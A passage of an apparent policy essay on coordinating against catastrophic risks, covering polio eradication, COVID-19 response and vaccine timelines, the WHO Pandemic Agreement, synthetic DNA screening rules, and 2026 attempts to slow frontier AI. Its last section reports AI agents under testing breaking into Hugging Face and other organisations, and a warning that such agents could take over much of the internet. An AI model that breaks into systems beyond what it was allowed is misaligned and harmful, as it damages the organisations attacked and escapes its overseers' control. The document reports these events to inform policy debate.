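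Polio is the clearest reason not to expect the same result again. Jonas Salk's vaccine came into use in 1955 and Albert Sabin's oral vaccine a few years later. In 1988 WHO's members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases have fallen by more than 99 per cent from about 350,000 a year, at a cost of roughly $20 billion. But wild poliovirus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together recorded 99 cases in 2024.

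Part of the obstacle to eradicating polio is political. The Taliban have banned house-to-house vaccination in areas they control, and gunmen have killed many vaccinators in Pakistan. Distrust grew after the CIA used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. But polio is biologically harder to eradicate than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers cannot find most carriers by looking for patients. Children need several doses, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains its strength and starts an outbreak where few people are immune. A vaccine that protected children for life after one dose and could never revert would help a great deal, even if the politics stayed the same.

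### Why neither success transfers easily

The ozone agreement led to the development of most of the technology needed for a complete ban. For smallpox, the technology came first and made a demanding joint effort feasible. Each success depended on conditions that are missing for nuclear weapons and only partly present for carbon emissions.

A country that keeps nuclear weapons after others have given them up gains an enormous advantage, whereas one that still has smallpox after others have got rid of it suffers for it. The last steps of disarmament are therefore the most dangerous to take on trust. No company can sell governments a harmless substitute for deterrence, and the states that would have to impose trade penalties for keeping nuclear weapons include the ones that own most of them. Smallpox left a small version of this problem too, since the United States and Russia each still hold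 stocks of the virus, officially for research, and WHO's members have put off destroying them for decades.

Carbon resembles CFCs more closely, and solar power became cheap through a similar cycle of policy and innovation. But fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, whereas CFCs were a minor product for a few dozen chemical companies. DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product, but Saudi Arabia can hardly do the same for oil. Trade penalties are also harder to apply. Customs officers could check whether a refrigerator contained a listed gas, but to tax the carbon in a steel beam they need to know which furnace made it and what that furnace burned. The European Union began taxing the carbon in imports of steel, cement and a few other goods in 2026.

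## COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Health workers could recognise smallpox by its rash, but many people with COVID-19 passed on the virus before they felt ill, and some never felt ill. WHO estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

The record of COVID-19 is detailed enough to show, stage by stage, whether people lacked knowledge or failed to use it. The pandemic itself never came close to ending civilisation, and Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes an existential catastrophe this century at only about 1 in 10,000, far below his estimate for engineered pathogens.

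### What governments did with the first warnings

On 31 December 2019, BlueDot, a Toronto company, warned its clients of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Its software scans news reports in 65 languages and uses machine learning to flag possible outbreaks for the company's epidemiologists to check. BlueDot also used airline ticket data to list the cities the disease was most likely to reach next. Bangkok topped the list, and on 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China.

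BlueDot was one of several sources of early warning. HealthMap, an automated service at Boston Children's Hospital, had flagged the cases on 30 December, and so had ProMED, an email service that disease experts edit. Taiwan wrote to WHO about them on 31 December. All of these warnings depended on doctors in Wuhan, who noticed the patients first.

Governments reacted very differently. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. In Wuhan, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues. China did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January, three days before it locked down the city. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most governments then did little for weeks. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a review that WHO's members had requested, later called February 2020 a lost month.

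South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases around 20 January, and German researchers had already published a working test. South Korean officials met test makers on 27 January and approved the first commercial kit on 4 February. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out its own kit in early February, but it often failed, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. The two countries had the same science, so the difference in early testing came from how their institutions used it.

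Delay greatly increases the number of infections when an epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, as they did in some Western cities in early March 2020, waiting a week multiplies the number of infected people by about five. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (2020) that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if three weeks earlier.

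Some of the hesitation came from ignorance. In January nobody knew how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and for months many health agencies underestimated how far it travels through the air. But Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March as its hospitals filled up, and Britain still waited two more weeks to do the same.

Officials also have to decide which warnings deserve a costly response. Suppose a service sends out 1,000 alerts a year and a pandemic starts once every 20 years, so that only one alert in 20,000 concerns a pandemic. A filter that caught every pandemic and threw out 99.9 per cent of the other alerts would still leave about 20 false alarms for each real one. HealthMap rated the Wuhan cases only three out of five for seriousness. More capable AI could probably judge this better, which would help governments more than hearing of an outbreak a day sooner.

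### Where the 342 days went

A team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design of a vaccine. Its messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, so the designers needed only the genome sequence, not the virus itself. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published.

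| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the design | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first batch | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 18.4% |
| Early trials, until the large trial began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 38.9% |
| Large trial, until the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | 32.7% |
| Further analysis and review | 16 November to 18 December | 32 | 9.4% |

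Even an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days, or less than 1 per cent of the total. Halving the time needed for the first batch and the early trials would have saved 98 days, or 29 per cent. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967. If a stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job takes 1 − f + f/s of its original time, so the saving can never exceed f.

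The two-day design relied on years of earlier research. Barney Graham of the National Institutes of Health, Jason McLellan and others had studied the related coronavirus that causes MERS, and had found that swapping two of the spike protein's building blocks holds the protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna used the same change. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, finding a design might take most of the total time. There is still no vaccine against HIV, which researchers identified in 1983.

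### Which stages AI could shorten

Moderna's large trial had 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. By the first analysis, 95 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19, 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of about 94 per cent (1 − 5/90). Such a trial produces a result sooner when its volunteers catch the virus faster. If infections are half as common, the company needs twice as long or twice as many people. AI could help by forecasting where the virus will spread next, so companies can recruit there.

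Regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers. Software could not have shortened this wait, because side effects can only be observed once they happen.

A challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, could show within weeks whether a vaccine works. It needs far fewer people than a conventional trial, but regulators and ethics committees must accept the risk. Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge study and infected the first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

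Governments also saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The United States did this with Moderna and others, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. A company spending only its own money would usually wait for the trial results. The fastest vaccine developed before then, against mumps, had taken about four years.

AI may help more with making and storing vaccines than it did with choosing their target. Many different mRNA sequences produce the same protein, but some break down faster than others. In *Algorithm for optimized mRNA design improves stability and immunogenicity* (2023), He Zhang and colleagues, several at the Chinese company Baidu, describe software that searches for the more durable ones. In mice, its designs raised antibody levels by up to 128 times compared with a standard method. If even a small part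 of that gain carried over to people, doses might be smaller and a factory could supply more people. A vaccine that lasted longer without a freezer would also reach more villages, as the freeze-dried smallpox vaccine did.

AI also helped find a treatment. In February 2020 the London company BenevolentAI used software that searches the medical literature to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19. Two years later RECOVERY, a large British trial, found that the drug cut deaths among hospital patients by 13 per cent. The company took weeks to identify the drug, and trials took up most of the following two years.

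The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days of identifying a virus. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), Gregory Barnsley and colleagues used a model to estimate that meeting this goal would have prevented about 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths, or about 11 million if governments had also invested more in factories and health systems.

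The first of those figures is strong evidence against the claim that capability adds little safety unless governance improves. However, CEPI's plan depends on both capability and governance. Before a pandemic, scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each dangerous virus family, and governments would agree on trial rules and pay for standby factories.

### Who got the vaccine

Vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) by Oliver Watson and colleagues. Many poor countries received hardly any doses during that time. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, whose factories COVAX relied on, restricted exports in March 2021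 as its own epidemic surged.

Watson and colleagues estimated that almost 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's goal of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), by Sam Moore and colleagues, estimated that a more generous scheme, in which countries shared doses without regard to wealth, would have saved 1.3 million lives by the end of 2021. The estimate rose to 3.8 million if richer countries also kept restrictions such as distancing for longer to make up for having fewer doses.

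These estimates are smaller than Barnsley's figure for earlier vaccines. The models differ too much to compare closely, but they suggest that speed mattered at least as much as fair distribution.

Countries failed to share vaccines mostly because their interests clashed. In early 2021, each dose a government sent abroad meant one fewer for its own voters. By 2022 there were more doses than countries could use, so rich countries gave up little by donating them. Poor countries then struggled more with doses close to expiry, a shortage of nurses and public doubts about the vaccines. More factories in 2021 would therefore have made sharing easier without making governments more generous.

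### Did trust or preparation save lives?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and its partners published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Both countries then had many deaths from COVID-19, which led researchers to ask whether preparation had made any difference.

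Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for season, altitude, population density, income and likely earlier exposure to coronaviruses. They adjusted the share of infected people who died for age, obesity, smoking and other factors. Then they checked the adjusted figures against 28 conditions that governments can influence.

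Neither the Global Health Security Index nor WHO's evaluations were associated with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government, trust in other people and less corruption were all associated with fewer infections. If the links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

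Trust could plausibly have such an effect, since people are more willing to stay at home if they believe their neighbours will too. But Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to identify causes. Trust is closely related to equality and honest government, which might matter more. Some of the surveys were conducted during the pandemic, so governments may have won trust by handling it well. Many of the infection figures are also rough. The estimate for Afghanistan was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range of 507 to 1,111.

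*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma et al., 2023) reached a different conclusion about preparation. The paper used excess deaths (deaths above those expected in normal times) because some countries record far more of their COVID-19 deaths than others. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate for that age. If a country with a young population would have had 10,000 deaths at American rates but had 20,000, its ratio is 2, even if it lost a smaller share of its population than the United States did.

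Before adjusting for age, countries with higher scores on the index had slightly higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.11. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates. With income held constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The relationship also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger EU countries the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic and −0.55 by July 2021.

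The result for preparation is fragile. Ledesma and colleagues found it when they used the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths, but not when they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. In countries with low scores, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's, and many of those countries keep too few death records to show which estimates are right. The income-adjusted result for the overall score also narrowly misses the strict threshold that the researchers set because they were running 57 tests (p = 0.0015 against a limit of 0.0009). Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

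A high score in one category of the index, "risk environment", was linked to fewer deaths in all three sets of estimates. The category covers political stability, government effectiveness, social conditions and infrastructure. The United States ranked first on the whole index but only 30th of 57 high-income countries in this category, and 40 of the 57 had lower death ratios than it did. Bollyky and his co-authors, however, found no significant link between government effectiveness and infections, so the two studies disagree on this as well as on preparation.

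*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 59 countries with complete monthly death records, suggests that the index partly measures how developed a country is. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Only the early detection and risk environment categories were significantly linked to deaths in 2021. Few poor countries have complete records, so the result may not apply to them.

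The evidence that good institutions helped is stronger than the evidence that high preparedness scores did. But comparing countries cannot show how much capability matters to the world as a whole. Every country had access to much the same science, so differences in how they fared mostly reflect age, wealth and governance. If a better vaccine had halved deaths in every country, these comparisons would not have shown the benefit.

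### The bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It does not bind any country yet, though WHO calls it legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until WHO's members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them, and 60 countries must then ratify it. The annex was due in May 2026. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, the negotiators reported significant progress when the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November and kept May 2027 as the new target, with three more sessions before then.

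Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of WHO, reports that in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their production as they made it. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

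Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that is 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

Poorer countries have good reason to want firm promises. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. Four years later WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts to supply vaccines or other help. Such a bargain is therefore possible, at least for one type of virus.

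Since then technology has made the bargain harder to strike. In 2007 a company generally needed a sample of the virus, which a government could refuse to hand over, but in 2020 Moderna needed only a sequence that anyone could download. Richer countries want anonymous access to sequences, but that would make benefit sharing impossible to enforce in practice, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains. Scientists can reply that open access let several teams start work on COVID-19 vaccines within days.

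The Africa Group, which negotiates for African states, has proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regional centres. A manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with the centre and sign a contract with WHO before seeing the samples or data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan argued that countries will share more quickly when they can trace what they receive in return.

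Many richer countries propose that a government should notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for Third World Network. The European Union fears that a government might otherwise not report a virus that has not yet infected anyone. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger. Several developing countries also say that if they must share a pathogen during a small outbreak, they should receive vaccines and other benefits at that stage. Some richer countries want the samples but have not agreed to provide benefits that early.

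These disputes stem from a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. A country that publishes a genetic sequence cannot take it back, but the vaccine arrives months later, when the manufacturer's own government may want to keep it. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. A contract between WHO and a manufacturer is much less reliable if the government of the country where the vaccine is made can block exports.

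The United States has made this problem worse by leaving WHO. Its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after Donald Trump ordered it. He said WHO had mishandled the pandemic and lacked independence from its member states. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and he complained that it paid far more than China. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to allow the doses to be exported. If sequences remain open to everyone, the United States will also be able to use them without sharing anything in return, which gives poorer countries another reason to insist on contracts.

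### Where better technology would still help

The annex would do little against a virus for which no one can make a vaccine. About 25 virus families are known to infect people, and scientists have studied some of them far less than coronaviruses. AI can already predict the shapes of many viral proteins from their sequences. This should help researchers choose targets and prepare prototype vaccines before an outbreak, though they will still have to test the vaccines in people.

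Existing COVID-19 vaccines also protect much better against severe illness than against infection, and the virus keeps changing. A vaccine that reliably blocked transmission and worked against future variants could have let countries stop the virus instead of living with it. Researchers have worked on such vaccines for years, including inhaled ones, but nobody yet has one that does both, so no political decision could have supplied it in 2021.

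Cleaner indoor air is another promising technology because it depends little on people's trust or cooperation, and protects even those who refuse vaccines or masks. Ventilation, filters and certain kinds of ultraviolet light can remove or kill airborne viruses in occupied rooms. There is still little evidence on how much these measures reduce infections in ordinary buildings, and owners would have to pay for equipment that mostly benefits other people.

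Detecting outbreaks before doctors notice them may be the most valuable improvement. BlueDot's software could find the Wuhan outbreak only after doctors had noticed unusual patients, by which time the virus had probably been circulating for several weeks. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers and look for unknown viruses. This is difficult because most of the material comes from harmless bacteria, but AI may become good at spotting the few suspicious fragments. If an outbreak doubles every five days, it is a sixteenth of the size when found 20 days earlier.

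Detecting a virus helps other countries only if the government that finds it tells them. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant, and South Africa reported it to WHO almost at once. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

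## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30, more than 300 times his estimate for natural pandemics. Anyone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs its genetic material, and one possible source is a company that sells DNA. Screening DNA orders costs little and the industry's main firms support it, but in most countries it is still voluntary.

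Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer submits a DNA sequence online and receives the molecule by post. Laboratories use these molecules to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial enzymes. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the same service could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since then as a series of reactive steps by government and private firms.

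To screen an order, a company first runs software that compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff look into who the customer is, where they work and why they want the DNA, and then decide whether to fill the order. They need this information because many people who order part of a dangerous virus are working on a vaccine or a test for it.

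Some screening software is free. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, publishes an open-source program called the Common Mechanism. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers a free service that encrypts each order before checking it, so customers don't have to reveal trade secrets.

Most of the expense of screening is staff time, and companies rarely publish figures for it. Suppose the software flags 20 of every 1,000 orders, and a biologist who costs the company $75 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order. The reviews then cost $3,000, or $3 for each of the 1,000 orders.

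### Why voluntary screening is unstable

Even a small cost matters when competitors can avoid it. In the example above, a company that skips screening can charge $3 less and ship the 20 flagged orders without delay. Gammack, who heads a synthetic DNA company that screens, says in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening sometimes means turning away revenue, and that a supplier that doesn't screen may win the order instead. Many of the larger firms belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system.

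Screening is also a "weakest link" good, like the eradication of smallpox. If nine out of ten companies refuse a dangerous order, the buyer can still go to the tenth. A company that screens therefore pays the full cost of protection that a competitor can undo, which is why Gammack and others in the industry have asked governments for regulation. A legal duty to screen would impose the cost on every supplier.

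Universal screening may not be necessary, though. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security. The charity wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep enough information secret that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax.

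If the 90 per cent applies to the companies that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have about a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of picking one that recognised the order. If that company reported the attempt, the police might find the buyer before a second try. If it only refused the order, the buyer could keep trying, so the duty to report suspicious orders may matter as much as the duty to refuse them.

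### The American policy of November 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), federally funded life-science researchers would have to buy their synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. On 5 May 2025, Donald Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

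The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in his order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, with a tool approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

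NIST will maintain the official list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with mock orders. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier that also sells to federally funded buyers might find it simplest to screen every order, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen. A future president could also weaken or cancel the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

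### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole American market. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as co-sponsor. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, explains that the bill would make every company that sells to American customers screen its orders, and would provide for audits and mock attacks. In mid-November that bill and a bipartisan one in the House of Representatives were still waiting for a vote. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

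Powerful opposition does not seem to explain the delay. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter describes "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds," as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

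This looks much more like weak political will than a clash of interests, unlike Saudi Arabia's opposition to phasing out oil. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Wiener's account of neglected risks also fits, since no voter has lived through an epidemic that began with a DNA order.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, says the act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and would cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The act was still a proposal in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law. Britain issued guidance in October 2024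 that asks suppliers to screen orders but does not require them to.

An American screening law would not cover suppliers in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and warns that customers could send orders to more permissive countries. It recommends that the two governments discuss screening, because neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

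Hopkins suggests that the size of the American market might partly substitute for a treaty. If foreign suppliers must screen orders in order to sell to Americans, many will do so without an agreement between governments. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put similar pressure on countries that had not joined. But a small foreign company with only local customers would lose no business by ignoring an American rule.

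### How much risk screening might remove

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about AI and biological weapons. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. That threshold is far below an existential catastrophe.

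The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. Asked to assume that language models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert raised the estimate to 1.5 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when the experts also assumed mandatory DNA screening and strong safeguards on AI models. If these risks held steady for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent without the new AI abilities, 14 per cent with them, and 4 per cent with the abilities, screening and safeguards all in place.

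On these figures, known measures would remove more than nine tenths of the danger that AI adds. This supports the argument from governance more strongly than the nuclear survey did, where all six policies together only halved the risk. But the estimate of 0.4 per cent assumes both measures, so it doesn't show what screening would achieve alone. Safeguards on models are also hard to enforce once a developer has published a model that anyone can download and modify, as many Chinese companies do. Where those safeguards fail, reducing the risk depends more on screening.

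Such forecasts deserve some caution. There are almost no recorded epidemics of this kind from which to estimate their frequency, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent is too small to mean much. Most of the experts also expected AI models to match the virologists only after 2030, but further tests for the study indicated that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

Doing well on a written test is different from helping someone in a laboratory. In a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, access to models from mid-2025 did not make novices significantly more successful at practical laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares this result with earlier forecasts. The general forecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most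 participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that they had expected the models to help more.

The trial may already be out of date, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025. The participants thought that if a later trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the risk of an outbreak would double. The forecasts are probably best read as a rough ranking. Informed people think AI could multiply a small risk several times over, and that screening and model safeguards would remove most of the increase.

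### What screening misses

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, reports how several American biosecurity experts reacted to the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped found SecureDNA, also welcomed the policy but objected that it exempts pieces shorter than 50 base pairs, even when someone buys many of them.

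Monrad and colleagues also warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because methods of assembling short pieces have improved. They are supporting work on tools for screening shorter fragments. These are harder to judge because many harmless organisms share them, so a company that checks them needs better software to avoid constant false alarms.

Benchtop synthesisers are a bigger gap, because their owners don't have to send a sequence to a company. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines. Monrad and colleagues believe that nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

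Gronvall adds that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without having any DNA synthesized. She thinks screening is necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. Sentinel Bio is starting work on other places where a supplier could notice misuse, including automated laboratories, contract research firms and collections of live pathogens.

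Despite these objections, screening is worth having. It can stop most would-be attackers even if a skilled one can evade it, and the people whom AI might newly enable are mostly less skilled. But a law could bring every supplier into the system and still leave a substantial risk.

### When detection becomes the bottleneck

In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein design could weaken existing screening software, and that updates restored most of the protection. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that screening needs regular maintenance, and that someone must pay for the updates and make sure suppliers install them.

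A simple model shows how this could change the bottleneck. Coverage is the share of suppliers that screen, and detection is the share of dangerous orders that their software recognises. If dangerous orders are spread evenly among suppliers, screening stops a share of them equal to coverage multiplied by detection. The table uses invented numbers to compare the situation before a screening law with a later one in which nearly every supplier screens but AI has made dangerous sequences much harder to recognise.

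| | Coverage | Detection | Orders stopped | Gain from 5 points more coverage | Gain from 5 points more detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a law | 60% | 90% | 54% | 4.5 points | 3 points |
| After a law, with more capable AI | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 points | 4.75 points |

Before the law, getting more suppliers to screen orders helps more than improving the screening software, so governance is the bottleneck. Afterwards, improving the software helps more, and the system stops fewer dangerous orders than at the start even though the law has worked. The model probably understates the value of coverage, because a malicious buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

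Today's evidence fits the first row better. Suppliers already have free software that recognises known threats, and the clearest gap is that they don't have to use it on orders from private customers. But detection has become less certain. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated further.

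AI can also improve detection. Database screening works best when a sequence resembles one already in the database, whereas a model trained on biological data might recognise a dangerous function in an unfamiliar sequence. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If independent tests confirm this, such a model might run inside a benchtop machine that never contacts a supplier.

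A supplier has no commercial reason to buy a screening tool that is stricter than the rules require, since a stricter tool would flag more orders and annoy more customers. Protection under the November policy will therefore depend heavily on the standard NIST sets and how often NIST raises that standard. The policy requires a review only once every four years, although NIST can update its list of dangerous sequences in between. Endy doubts that NIST will get the money for all its new work, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding."

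## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI development

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work at AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow down their industry. The AI executives who had asked for compulsory DNA screening a month earlier wanted rules for a different industry. Before AI can make the world safer, its developers have to build it safely. Many of them now say that this is unlikely at the current speed, and that no company can slow down much unless its competitors do too.

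### From a dropped pledge to the first pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them.

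On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, called *Pacing the Frontier*, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

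IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning behind the letter, which by its later count had more than 1,300 signatures. It found some evidence that companies are close to automating their research. In one forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, AI does over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. However, independent tests up to August showed no recent acceleration in models' capabilities. IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure. It proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky, and encourage any company that reaches that point to move staff and computers to safety work or to new uses of existing models.

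Two weeks before the letter, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic stopped some of its tests and its riskier training for several weeks.

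### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

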